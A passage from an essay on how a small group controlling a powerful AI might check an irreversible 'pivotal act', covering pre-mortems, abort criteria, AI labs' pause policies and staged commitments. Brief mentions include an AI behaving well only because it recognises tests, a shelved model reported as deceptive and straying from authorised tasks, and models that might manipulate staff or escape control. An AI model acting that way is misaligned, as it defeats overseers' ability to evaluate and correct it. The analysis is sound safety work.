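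Some evidence also comes from real intelligence work. Mandel and colleagues cite a study by Stastny and Lehner of a classified prediction market, in which American analysts forecast world events and could see the combined estimate. Their forecasts were substantially more accurate than those analysts had produced in the usual way on the same questions. But Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report that the agencies have struggled to bring such methods into their regular papers.

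*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, another RAND paper (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), proposes a compromise in which forecasting supports scenario planning and red teams instead of replacing them. This seems sensible, since analysts can use scenarios to identify what might happen and forecasts to estimate how likely it is. It may also make agencies more willing to accept forecasting.

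### What five people would have to do

Five people are enough for most of the benefit if they make different mistakes. Suppose each member's estimate is typically wrong by the same amount, and a share ρ of the variance in their errors comes from something they have in common. The typical error of the average of n members, as a fraction of one member's, is then

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If five members' errors are unrelated, the standard deviation of the error in their average estimate is 45% of a single member's. If half of the error variance is common to all of them, the figure is 77%, and adding any number of similar members could not bring it below 71%. As with voting, the group gains more from separate sources of information than from extra people.

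Before any discussion, the members would each need to write down an estimate in answer to the same question. Unlike "Is the rival close?", the question would need a date and a definition clear enough to leave no doubt afterwards about who was right.

Analysts should use numbers as well when they state probabilities. Mandel and Tetlock recall that Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, asked colleagues what they understood by "serious possibility" in a 1951 estimate about a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia. Their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance. Directive 203 now assigns probability ranges to such words, but "likely" still covers 55% to 80%.

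The choice between mean and median matters when one member is far more alarmed than the others. If four members put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the fifth puts it at 40%, the mean is 9.6%, but the median is 2%, the same as it would be without the fifth member's estimate. A group considering an irreversible action should probably use the mean, and should certainly ask the fifth member why. Averaging is useful for combining judgments that nobody can check, but if the fifth member has noticed that a crucial document is forged, the others should examine the document instead.

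Forecasting researchers often make the average more extreme, because combined forecasts tend to be too cautious. A controlling group should be wary of this adjustment, which would move the 9.6% back toward zero. It is justified only for people whose past forecasts have proved underconfident, and the group won't know whether its own have unless its members have been forecasting smaller events and recording how accurate they were.

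Even well-calibrated members can estimate only the possibilities that someone has thought to list.

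## Pre-mortems: imagining that the plan has failed

A group can add to its list of possibilities by holding a pre-mortem. This takes about an hour and needs no outsiders, so even a very secretive group could do it.

### The procedure

The exercise comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, whose article *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) sets out the steps.

1. Everyone on the team learns the plan.
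2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, each person separately writes down every reason they can think of, including the ones they would normally be too tactful to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until they have recorded them all.
5. The project manager later goes through the list, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

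The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a summary of Klein's earlier book, recommends dealing with the two or three gravest concerns first and reviewing the list every three or four months. A controlling group could also turn some items into conditions for stopping the plan.

In a pre-mortem, the leader asks what did go wrong, rather than what could, as in an ordinary review. According to the Weather Service's summary, people who are asked what could go wrong still assume that the plan will work, which limits what they look for. They may also sense that the leader doesn't want to hear about anything that would stop the project. In a pre-mortem nobody has to argue that failure is likely, so naming a cause doesn't look disloyal.

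In a pre-mortem, pointing out a flaw in the plan may even look clever. In *Strategic decisions*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Klein says people start competing to find a problem nobody else has thought of. McDermott (2023), who attended one of Klein's sessions as a new graduate, remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged.

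In one of Klein's examples, about software for planning air campaigns, a man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting used the pre-mortem to point out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The exercise seems well suited to people like these, or like the Joint Chiefs in 1961, who keep their doubts to themselves. It is harder to make it work with members who have persuaded one another.

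### What the 1989 study measured

Klein's article cites a single study, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, and states that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

Collins explains in *The premortem* that, in a study by Mitchell and colleagues, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Another guide, *The pre-mortem*, adds that the reasons were also more specific. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were, and a specific reason can still be wrong.

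Other publications have repeated the mistake and added to it. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) repeats the claim that the technique makes people 30% better at identifying reasons. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study of help for smokers at a health centre, credits the 1989 experiment with a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, although the experiment counted reasons and did not measure forecasting accuracy.

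More reasons could still be valuable. Suppose each of five members has a 20% chance of thinking of a particular flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one thinks of it is 67%. If giving 30% more reasons raised each member's chance to 26%, the group's chance would rise to 78%. But if no member could think of the flaw, the chance stays at zero.

### Lower confidence

The best-supported effect of a pre-mortem is lower confidence in the plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested this in 2010 with 178 university students, who each used one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Collins reports that the pre-mortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. The students then thought of solutions, and confidence rose most among those who had done the pre-mortem. That rise is reasonable if the solutions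 were good, but the experiment could not show whether they were.

*Premortem*, a 2020 conference poster by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, describes two smaller experiments about a university's plan for responding to a security breach. In the first, with 53 students, those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task (p = 0.024). The second, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing a pre-mortem alone and in a group, but with so few people it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

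In 2004 Sanna and Schwarz reported that students became less overconfident about a coming exam if they first listed reasons they might do poorly. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues could not reproduce this in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018). Those students considered what might go wrong rather than assuming that it had, so the failed replication is at least compatible with Klein's view that the wording matters.

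Lower confidence is an improvement only for people who were too confident to begin with. The experiments by Veinott and colleagues and by Keysor and colleagues each used only one plan, so neither can show whether a pre-mortem makes people doubt bad plans more than good ones. People told that a plan has failed will find reasons for the failure whether the plan is good or bad, so the existence of a list of reasons, like the existence of a devil's advocate's objections, is not evidence for or against the plan.

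Other quick methods can also reduce confidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports an experiment in which two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence among national security officials. A pre-mortem should therefore do more than reduce confidence if it is to justify taking an hour.

### More risks named

A pre-mortem probably helps people find more risks. The most realistic comparison, which Gallop and Bischoff published in 2016, used 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in teams of four to six. Each team learned either brainstorming or the pre-mortem, then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a fuse that would detonate it near a ship instead of on contact. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used.

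The pre-mortem teams named significantly more risks that the panel rated both creative and plausible, and they proposed better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check for "black swans", potentially catastrophic problems that the original planners had missed. The pre-mortem teams found more of these too. Gallop's dissertation on the study, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the pre-mortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests.

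This is the best evidence that a pre-mortem finds risks that matter, but the 101 participants made up only about 20 teams. The reason for the advantage is also unclear. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that groups brainstorming together produce fewer unique ideas than the same people working alone. If Gallop's pre-mortem teams wrote down their reasons separately, as Klein prescribes, some of the gain may have come from writing alone rather than from imagining failure. A fairer test would compare the pre-mortem with people writing separately about what could go wrong.

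Two experiments compared the pre-mortem with imagining a worst case. The methods produced about the same number of reasons in one experiment, which had 72 participants, but the pre-mortem produced more in the other, which had 82 participants and a less familiar plan. In both experiments the methods produced different kinds of reasons, so a group with two hours available might do both.

Bettin, Steelman and colleagues describe two pre-mortems in *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* (2022). Their team of six was designing a device that libraries would lend out to connect people with little computer experience to human tutors. In an hour and a half in total, the team came up with 30 possible failures and 33 solutions, 15 of which no member had considered before. It also realised that it had only worked with lenders who were already enthusiastic about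 its tutoring. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these ideas an ordinary meeting would have produced.

Practitioners' reports are also encouraging but hard to interpret. Writing for the Atlantic Council, a former red-team leader named Miller, who learned the technique from Paul Van Riper, recalls that the pre-mortem taught reviewers something new in every one of a couple of dozen reviews of American military concepts. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* credits it with greatly helping project teams at the Savannah River nuclear site. Learning something new is a low standard, though, when several informed people spend an hour discussing only failure.

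### Better results

Only one of the experiments found that people did better at the task itself. *Premortem light* (2016) describes 48 army cadets, or 52 by a later count, who worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a shortened pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the pre-mortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one idea less often and made significantly fewer errors, without taking longer overall. This shows that the exercise can improve performance when people act on a plan soon afterwards, although a field challenge resembles a controlling group's decision only slightly.

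The largest set of tests found no such benefit. *Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022), covers three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people recruited online. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly and explained why, while others imagined doing well, imagined an unspecified outcome or did nothing. The pre-mortem reduced confidence, particularly compared with imagining success, but did not affect whether people then took steps to improve their results, such as doing more research or changing a prediction.

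As a side effect, people who imagined failing were more likely to blame things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, than their own skill or effort. This may often be correct in basketball predictions, since an injury can easily make a good forecast wrong. But people who imagined succeeding attributed less to luck, which suggests that people were protecting their opinion of themselves.

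Blaming outside causes can be useful. Bettin's team listed failures it could not prevent, such as a breakdown of the video service, and then designed messages to reassure users when they happened. But members of a controlling group might list what rivals and governments could do and leave out their own misreading of the evidence. Gandhi and colleagues tested individuals. In a group, a colleague might correct this omission, or might have the same reasons for avoiding the subject.

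No experiment here followed important real plans to see whether those given a pre-mortem turned out better. A study of two other methods for foreseeing hazards suggests how to start. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared the methods' output at a clinic with risks identified by looking back. Gallop and Bischoff's torpedo scenario did something similar for pre-mortems, but for only one project.

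### Whether it can stop a plan

Kahneman liked the pre-mortem but guessed that a group about to adopt a plan would generally make some sensible adjustments and go ahead rather than abandon it. Kahneman also observed that leaders resist most procedures for improving decisions because they don't want anyone to question their judgment, yet "people just love the premortem". Leaders may like it because it is unlikely to stop their plans. Colby's staff had found that managers preferred the challenge procedures least likely to have an effect.

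Koller and Lovallo place the pre-mortem after the decision to proceed, to reduce the risks rather than reopen the choice. Kahneman's version, which Sookocheff quotes in *The Premortem*, takes place when an organisation has nearly decided but has not formally committed itself. A controlling group facing an irreversible act should hold the pre-mortem before it commits itself, since adjustments are of little use if the act itself is the mistake.

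Koller and Lovallo also advise against letting the chief executive run the session. Klein's last step has a related weakness, because it lets the project manager decide what to do about the list, and few project managers will conclude that their project should end. The group could instead have each member privately estimate the chance of disaster before and after the exercise, then vote again on whether to proceed.

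### A pre-mortem before an irreversible act

Suppose five people control an AI that could disable the chips in every rival laboratory. They expect to use it next week because they believe one rival is months away from building an AI that would kill everyone. Someone who did not design the plan asks them to imagine that a year has passed and that going ahead was a disaster. After ten minutes of writing, their combined list of reasons for the failure might look like this.

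- The rival was years away. We had relied on one informant.
- Hospitals and power grids used the same chips, and they failed too.
- A government with nuclear weapons took the sabotage for the start of a war.
- One laboratory had a site we didn't know about and carried on in secret.
- The AI had behaved well in our tests because it could tell that they were tests.
- We had not agreed on what to do next, and fell out over who should control the AI.

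Some of these would be fairly easy to act on. The group could look for a second source on the rival, or find out what else runs on the chips. But no small adjustment removes the possibility of nuclear war, so the members would have to ask whether they should act at all. The first and last items are the group's own mistakes. Gandhi's results suggest people tend to leave such mistakes out, so the person running the session could ask for a separate list of them.

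The group should also run a pre-mortem on the decision to wait. If a pre-mortem lowers people's confidence in whichever plan they examine, then running one only on the plan to act would push them toward inaction, much as a warning against one bias can push people into the opposite bias. The imagined reasons that waiting failed might include a rival finishing early, or the group losing its lead before it could use that lead.

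Neither list would contain a failure that depends on something no member knows. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, would hardly react. A pre-mortem could easily have produced "the explosion was much bigger than we calculated", but probably not the reason, because the designers shared the false assumption. The fallout reached inhabited islands, and even this vague warning might have persuaded them to clear a larger area beforehand. A controlling group can sometimes prepare for an effect without knowing its cause, but it's hard to say what the equivalent precaution would be for an AI that can act anywhere.

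A long list can also make people forget that it is incomplete. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of problems that stop a car from starting and asked them to estimate how often each was the cause. When the diagram left out whole groups of causes, people should have moved the missing probability to "all other problems", but they moved very little of it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* sums this up as "out of sight is out of mind". Bettin and colleagues warn that a pre-mortem can't guarantee completeness, and that in very hazardous work it should only supplement more deliberate methods. They suggest combining it with existing lists of known risks.

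Klein is more hopeful about supposedly unimaginable disasters. In a 2021 interview with Red Team Thinking, he says that when he studied black swans, he almost always found people who had warned of them. As with the warnings before 7 October, this is partly because investigators know afterwards what to look for. But if Klein is even partly right, someone outside the group of five may already know about the failure that the five cannot imagine. They could at least hold another pre-mortem with the engineers who built the AI, who may know of faults that the people in charge have never heard about.

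## Abort criteria fixed in advance

A group can turn some of the possible failures it listed in a pre-mortem into conditions for stopping. The five people planning to disable every rival's chips listed the possibility that their only informant was wrong and the rival was still years away. They could agree now to call off the operation unless a second source confirms the rival's progress by noon on Friday.

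### What a criterion has to specify

An abort criterion has four parts: an observable, a threshold, a named judge and a required action. Here the observable is what sources other than the first informant report about the rival. The threshold is one credible report, by noon on Friday, that the rival is within six months of building a dangerous AI. The judge might be an intelligence officer who had no part in the plan. If no such report arrives, the required action is to stand down and set no new date without another vote.

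An abort criterion is easy to get around if it lacks a threshold, a person assigned to judge whether it has been met, or an agreed response. Without a threshold, members can find something encouraging in almost any report. If no one is assigned to judge, each member may wait for another to speak up. And if the group hasn't agreed what it will do, it can admit that things look bad and carry on anyway.

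Kennedy could cancel the Bay of Pigs landing up to a deadline, but he had no preset condition for doing so. If he had committed in writing in February to cancel unless a beaten force could escape to the mountains, Bissell's answer in March about the new landing site would have met the condition for cancelling.

### Whether people really persist with failing plans

The usual argument for fixing criteria early is that people tend to persist with a failing course, which is known as escalation of commitment. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the classic experiment, in which 240 business students played an executive with research money to invest. Some chose which of a company's two divisions should get the first $10 million. They then learned how that division had done and divided another $20 million between the two. Students whose choice had done badly gave it 64.8% of the new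 money, compared with 46.0% from students whose choice had done well. The effect was weaker among students who had not made the first choice themselves.

Staw's result is less solid than its fame suggests. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) points out that his students couldn't work out which division would earn more, so putting money into the weaker one was not clearly a mistake. In the paper's seven similar comparisons, 365 people made decisions about advertising and product design, reinvesting on average 54% after bad results and 55% after good ones. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) repeated Staw's experiment and found that people put more money into the more promising project. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025)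 found partial support for the original result.

A better-designed experiment did find escalation, but with a different cause. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, asked MBA students whether to launch a product, then gave them later figures that made dropping it clearly the better choice. Students who had little responsibility for the launch but had liked the product at first persisted as much as students who were responsible for it. They gave their first impression too much weight when they read the new figures. If the same is true of a controlling group, giving the final decision to a different member who also supported the plan won't help much, because that member starts with the same favourable impression.

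Clear bad news seems to make people less likely to keep investing in a failing project. In one experiment, the more dry wells petroleum geologists had paid for, the less willing they were to keep drilling. In another, people who were used to ambiguous results kept investing after bad ones, but did so less if they had a standard to judge the results by. An abort criterion provides such a standard.

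Leaders may also persist because others admire persistence. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports experiments with 3,888 people in which observers entrusted 29% more money to decision-makers who escalated their commitment. A leader who abandons a plan may therefore look unreliable. If everyone agreed beforehand on the condition for stopping, a leader who stops when it is met is keeping their word, which should make stopping easier.

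### A rule or a new decision-maker

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several remedies for escalation. The three that worked best were making failure less threatening to the decision-maker, setting minimum targets in advance, and judging people on how they decided rather than the outcome. Two later experiments did not reproduce the benefit of the third, even with a larger sample and a stronger version of the treatment.

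The most useful comparison for a controlling group is *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997), which tested five remedies for the bias toward continuing a failing project on senior executives. Better information didn't help much. Neither did having the executives write their own stopping rule, which some then ignored, according to Biyalogorsky and colleagues. A rule the experimenters set in advance worked much better, and bringing in a new person to make the second decision worked slightly better still. None of the remedies removed the bias completely.

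A new decision-maker's small advantage may not hold everywhere. When banks gave troubled loans to a different officer, escalation fell but did not disappear. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tried separating the first decision from the later one in a working organisation and found only conditional support for it. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) found cases in which keeping the same person was better. In these cases, they had presented the project from the start as an option, to continue or drop depending on later events. People who had seen it this way took bad news about those events more seriously than newcomers did.

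A controlling group can rarely bring in an outsider at the last minute, so a rule is more practical. But the group would normally write the rule itself, and that was the kind of rule that helped the executives least. It would do better to ask someone who doesn't favour the plan to set the threshold.

### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Large clinical trials routinely use abort criteria. In a typical trial of a new drug, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. An independent monitoring committee, usually several doctors and a statistician with no stake in the drug, sees the results for each group as they come in, but the company and the researchers running the trial do not. The trial's written plan specifies when the committee will look at the results and how large a difference between the groups should lead it to recommend stopping.

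The threshold has to allow for repeated looks, because each one is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance that a drug with no effect will appear to have one. If they apply that standard at each of five evenly spaced looks, the chance rises to about 14%. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a boundary that keeps the total at 5% by requiring much stronger evidence at the early looks. The table applies it to a trial with two equal groups, in which the committee looks after every 50 deaths. The p-value is the probability of an imbalance at least this large if the drug had no effect.

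| Deaths so far | p-value needed to stop | Smallest imbalance that stops the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.000005 | 42 to 8 |
| 100 | 0.0013 | 67 to 33 |
| 150 | 0.008 | 92 to 58 |
| 200 | 0.023 | 117 to 83 |
| 250 | 0.041 | 142 to 108 |

Under this trial's rule, the committee recommends stopping if, at any interim analysis, one group has had at least 34 more deaths than the other.

A heart-drug trial in the late 1980s shows why doctors need such rules. After a heart attack, many patients have irregular heartbeats that make sudden death more likely. Doctors widely prescribed encainide and flecainide to suppress these beats, and some thought it unethical to give anyone a placebo. In April 1989 the monitoring committee recommended ending the part of the trial that tested these drugs because more patients were dying on them. By the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared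 with 26 of 743 on the placebo. The doctors had erred in good faith, and they probably couldn't have discovered the error from their own patients, since some heart patients die whatever they take.

The committee's recommendation is usually only advice, but it carries a lot of weight because a company that rejected it would have to defend itself to regulators and ethics boards. The company can also end a trial for its own reasons. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Knowing When to Pull the Plug on Your Experimental Drug* lists new competition and a change of strategy among them.

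A controlling group could copy the independent judge and the written threshold, but it would not have a steady supply of results. A trial committee counts deaths among hundreds of similar patients, whereas the five people with the chip plan would have a few reports about one laboratory, so nobody could calculate how often their criterion would be wrong.

### Challenger

Before it lost the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, NASA also had a rule for halting launches. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On a flight in 1985, hot gas ate through one of the main rings and damaged its backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, then imposed a launch constraint that barred shuttle flights until engineers had dealt with the problem or someone had formally justified an exception. Mulloy waived the constraint for every later flight, including Challenger's.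 The presidential commission on the accident found that the senior officials who approved the launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

The forecast for the night before Challenger's launch was well below freezing. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the seal temperature on the coldest earlier flight, when gas had leaked past the seals. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster project manager, objected that the eve of a launch was a bad time to invent new criteria, and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers conferred privately. One told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and they withdrew the recommendation. A seal failed the next morning, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

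Contractors normally had to show that the shuttle was safe to fly before a launch. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that before the Challenger launch in 1986 they had to prove beyond doubt that it was unsafe. Neither the engineers nor NASA had enough cold-weather results to prove their case. When evidence is this thin, the side that has to prove its case will lose. NASA managers put engineers in much the same position before the loss of Columbia in 2003.

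Mulloy's complaint about the timing was fair, since a threshold proposed the night before a launch can easily look arbitrary. Seals had also leaked on a much warmer flight, so the case for 53°F was not obvious. But if NASA had put 53°F in its launch rules a year earlier, Mulloy would have needed evidence that a colder launch was safe.

A group can put the burden of proof on those who want to act by making missing information a reason to stop. The five with the chip plan do this if they require a second source by Friday. If they instead agreed to stop only when a source contradicted the informant, they would go ahead if nobody found out either way. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that, in a government AGI project, clear evidence that nobody can develop reliable tests for dangerous abilities should be enough reason to halt work on more capable systems.

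### Whoever writes the rule can waive it

Mulloy had imposed the constraint, so he could also waive it. A controlling group can likewise waive any criterion it adopts, because by definition nobody can overrule it in time. When a criterion is met, the members will probably have an argument for why this case is different, and the argument may be a good one.

The group can still make an abort criterion harder to waive. It could require a unanimous vote and a delay of several days, or tell outsiders about the criterion so that they would notice if the group ignored it, though telling outsiders works poorly when the plan is secret. The group could also make its approval of the plan expire unless renewed, so that the plan stops if the group does nothing.

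A stronger method is to give someone outside the group something that the action requires, such as part of a password, and have that person release it only if the conditions hold. This works by enlarging the controlling group, because the keyholder can now block the action. It fails if the keyholder gives in to frightened colleagues who insist that there is no time left.

### AI companies' promises to halt

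In September 2023 Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy that required stronger protections as its models became more dangerous. If the protections did not keep up with the models, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The policy tied an abort criterion to a definite action, but Anthropic itself judged whether the criterion had been met.

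The thresholds were also incomplete. Hastings-Woodhouse noted in 2025 that Anthropic had not yet specified which abilities would put a model in the fourth of its safety levels, although it expected to reach that level within two years. xAI was the only developer that had named the tests it would use, but it had not decided which scores would trigger a response.

Anthropic has revised the policy repeatedly. Version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, which Anthropic described as a minor revision in its summary of changes, narrowed the third level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The change may have been sensible, but a company will find it hard to convince outsiders of that if it adjusts a threshold just before the threshold applies.

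Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made a much larger change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped the commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular reports on overall risk and a list of nonbinding safety goals. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's protections if they were more effective and cost about the same. Outside reviewers with no major conflicts of interest are to examine the risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps this structure.

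Competition was the main reason for the change. Earlier versions of the policy had already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and weak regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who, alluding to Ulysses, wrote that the company preferred flexibility to tying itself to the mast. Ulysses's commitment also relied on his crew, who had orders to ignore him if he asked to be untied.

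The argument about rivals has some force. If an equally dangerous model is already on sale, withholding a second one prevents less harm, and the careful company may lose influence over what happens next. But if every company makes an exception for this case, the least careful one can release the others from their promises. OpenAI's April 2025 framework contained a similar exception. Breaking a promise also makes later promises less credible. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

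A controlling group with a decisive lead would have no rival to cite as a reason for ignoring its abort criteria, so it should be able to keep to them when a company in a race could not. But the group most likely to attempt a pivotal act is one that believes a rival is close behind, and it would find that reason persuasive.

Two companies have nevertheless held back models since then. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. At the end of that month Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models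 so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

These decisions show that a company will sometimes give up a valuable release over safety, even with rivals close behind. They are weaker evidence that abort criteria work. Outsiders can't tell whether a fixed threshold forced OpenAI's decision or its executives used their judgment after seeing the results, and Anthropic made its decision nine months after removing its pause commitment. Both companies can also reverse the decision to withhold a release at any time, and a withheld model may still be in use inside the company. Stix and colleagues want safety frameworks to cover such internal use explicitly, with a board to oversee it.

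In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would give the government part of the power to stop, by letting it block risky training. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Letting any worker call a halt

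The first person to notice a danger may be too junior to have any say over the plan. Some industries therefore give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt work without fear of punishment if it looks unsafe. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops it. In American law, a 1980 Supreme Court ruling protects workers who refuse a dangerous task but doesn't let them halt other people's work.

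Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar right for a government AGI project. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once by telling one designated colleague. Senior staff would take turns in that post, and whoever held it would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The worker would then have about an hour to justify the halt to the teams that monitor compliance and risk. If those teams found the threat credible, they would refer it to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. The board would decide whether to extend the halt. Training could resume only after the technical team had presented evidence that it was safe. NASA reversed this burden of proof before the Challenger launch. The President could also order a halt.

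Letting so many people halt the work guarantees false alarms. If each of 100 workers has a 1% chance of calling a needless halt in a given month, at least one will do so in 63% of months. But losing an hour a month does very little harm, and requiring higher approval for longer halts prevents most of the disruption that a single mistaken worker could cause.

Hastings-Woodhouse also considers the risk that a saboteur would slow the project by using the right to halt it. Workers could instead request a halt, and managers would have to review the request quickly. This might still be too slow if a model can escape control within minutes, and nobody knows whether one could.

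Fear of calling a halt may be a bigger problem than sabotage. Israeli intelligence analysts had the right to write dissenting memos but rarely used it. If a project of several hundred people went a year without a halt, its leaders should probably suspect that the staff were afraid to call one.

### When the rule is wrong

The people who write a criterion can't foresee every situation, so it will sometimes require them to stop when they should continue. The risk grows with the number of criteria. Suppose the five people turn all six items on their pre-mortem list into criteria, and each criterion has an independent 5% chance of stopping a sound plan. The chance that at least one will stop it is 26%. If the members believe that failing to act would be fatal, they will find this risk hard to accept, and after a few false alarms they could start to issue waivers as routinely as NASA did.

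The group can limit the damage from a badly written criterion by choosing a milder action. Most criteria could require the group to pause for a week and vote again, and only the few conditions that would clearly make the plan wrong would require cancellation. The group should also decide in advance who may override a criterion, and require written reasons. It can revise a criterion at any time before the condition arises, but should treat any later revision as an override, subject to the same rules.

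Rehearsals can expose bad criteria too. Shortly before the Apollo 11 moon landing in July 1969, flight controllers in a simulation saw a computer alarm they didn't recognise and called off the landing. The instructors told them afterwards that they could safely have continued. The controllers then reviewed the possible alarms and listed those that required an abort. When a similar alarm appeared during the real descent, they told the astronauts within seconds to carry on. A controlling group could likewise test its criteria on invented scenarios, including some in which the plan is sound, to see which criteria would stop it.

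Some abort criteria also have to stop applying after a certain point. Before each take-off, pilots calculate a speed above which they will continue even if an engine fails, because too little runway remains to stop. The chip plan has a similar point, because a group that stopped after disabling half the chips would have made enemies of every government and still left some rivals able to build a dangerous AI. So its abort criteria would have to depend on things it can observe before it disables the first chip.

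## Staged commitments and reversible steps

Abort criteria are of little use to the five people with the chip plan once they have disabled the first chip. They could instead divide the plan into stages, commit to one stage at a time, and vote again before each.

A group that stages an action learns by carrying out a small part of it, whereas a group that delays hopes to learn something while it waits. Staging also makes stopping the default, since the action ends after each step unless the group votes to continue. Under a typical abort criterion, the action continues unless a bad sign appears. A group can use both by writing down before each step which results would rule out the next.

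### The value of keeping a choice open

The theory behind staging comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered wild land that nobody can restore after developing it. If people may later learn how much the wild land was worth, developing it now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Economists call the value of keeping that chance quasi-option value.

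Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give a simple version with two periods. Suppose that developing now brings an immediate gain B. In the second period the development turns out either well, with probability p, and brings a further gain G, or badly, and brings a loss L. Developing now is worth B + pG − (1 − p)L on average. Waiting for the truth and developing only if the news is good is worth pG. So it is better to develop now only if

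B > (1 − p)L

The gain from taking an irreversible action early has to exceed the expected loss from being stuck with a bad result. The value of a good result doesn't affect this comparison, because someone who waits gets it too. Stressing how good the result could be is therefore not a reason to hurry. Irreversible actions can still be justified, since the gain from acting early is sometimes large. The OECD points out in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that waiting has this extra value only if there is a chance to learn something.

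Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their best-known example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year, which now sells for $200. Next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building today is worth $600 on average, so the usual rule is to build. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) examines how this option value relates to the earlier one. The two can differ in size because Dixit and Pindyck's also includes any gain or loss from postponement itself.

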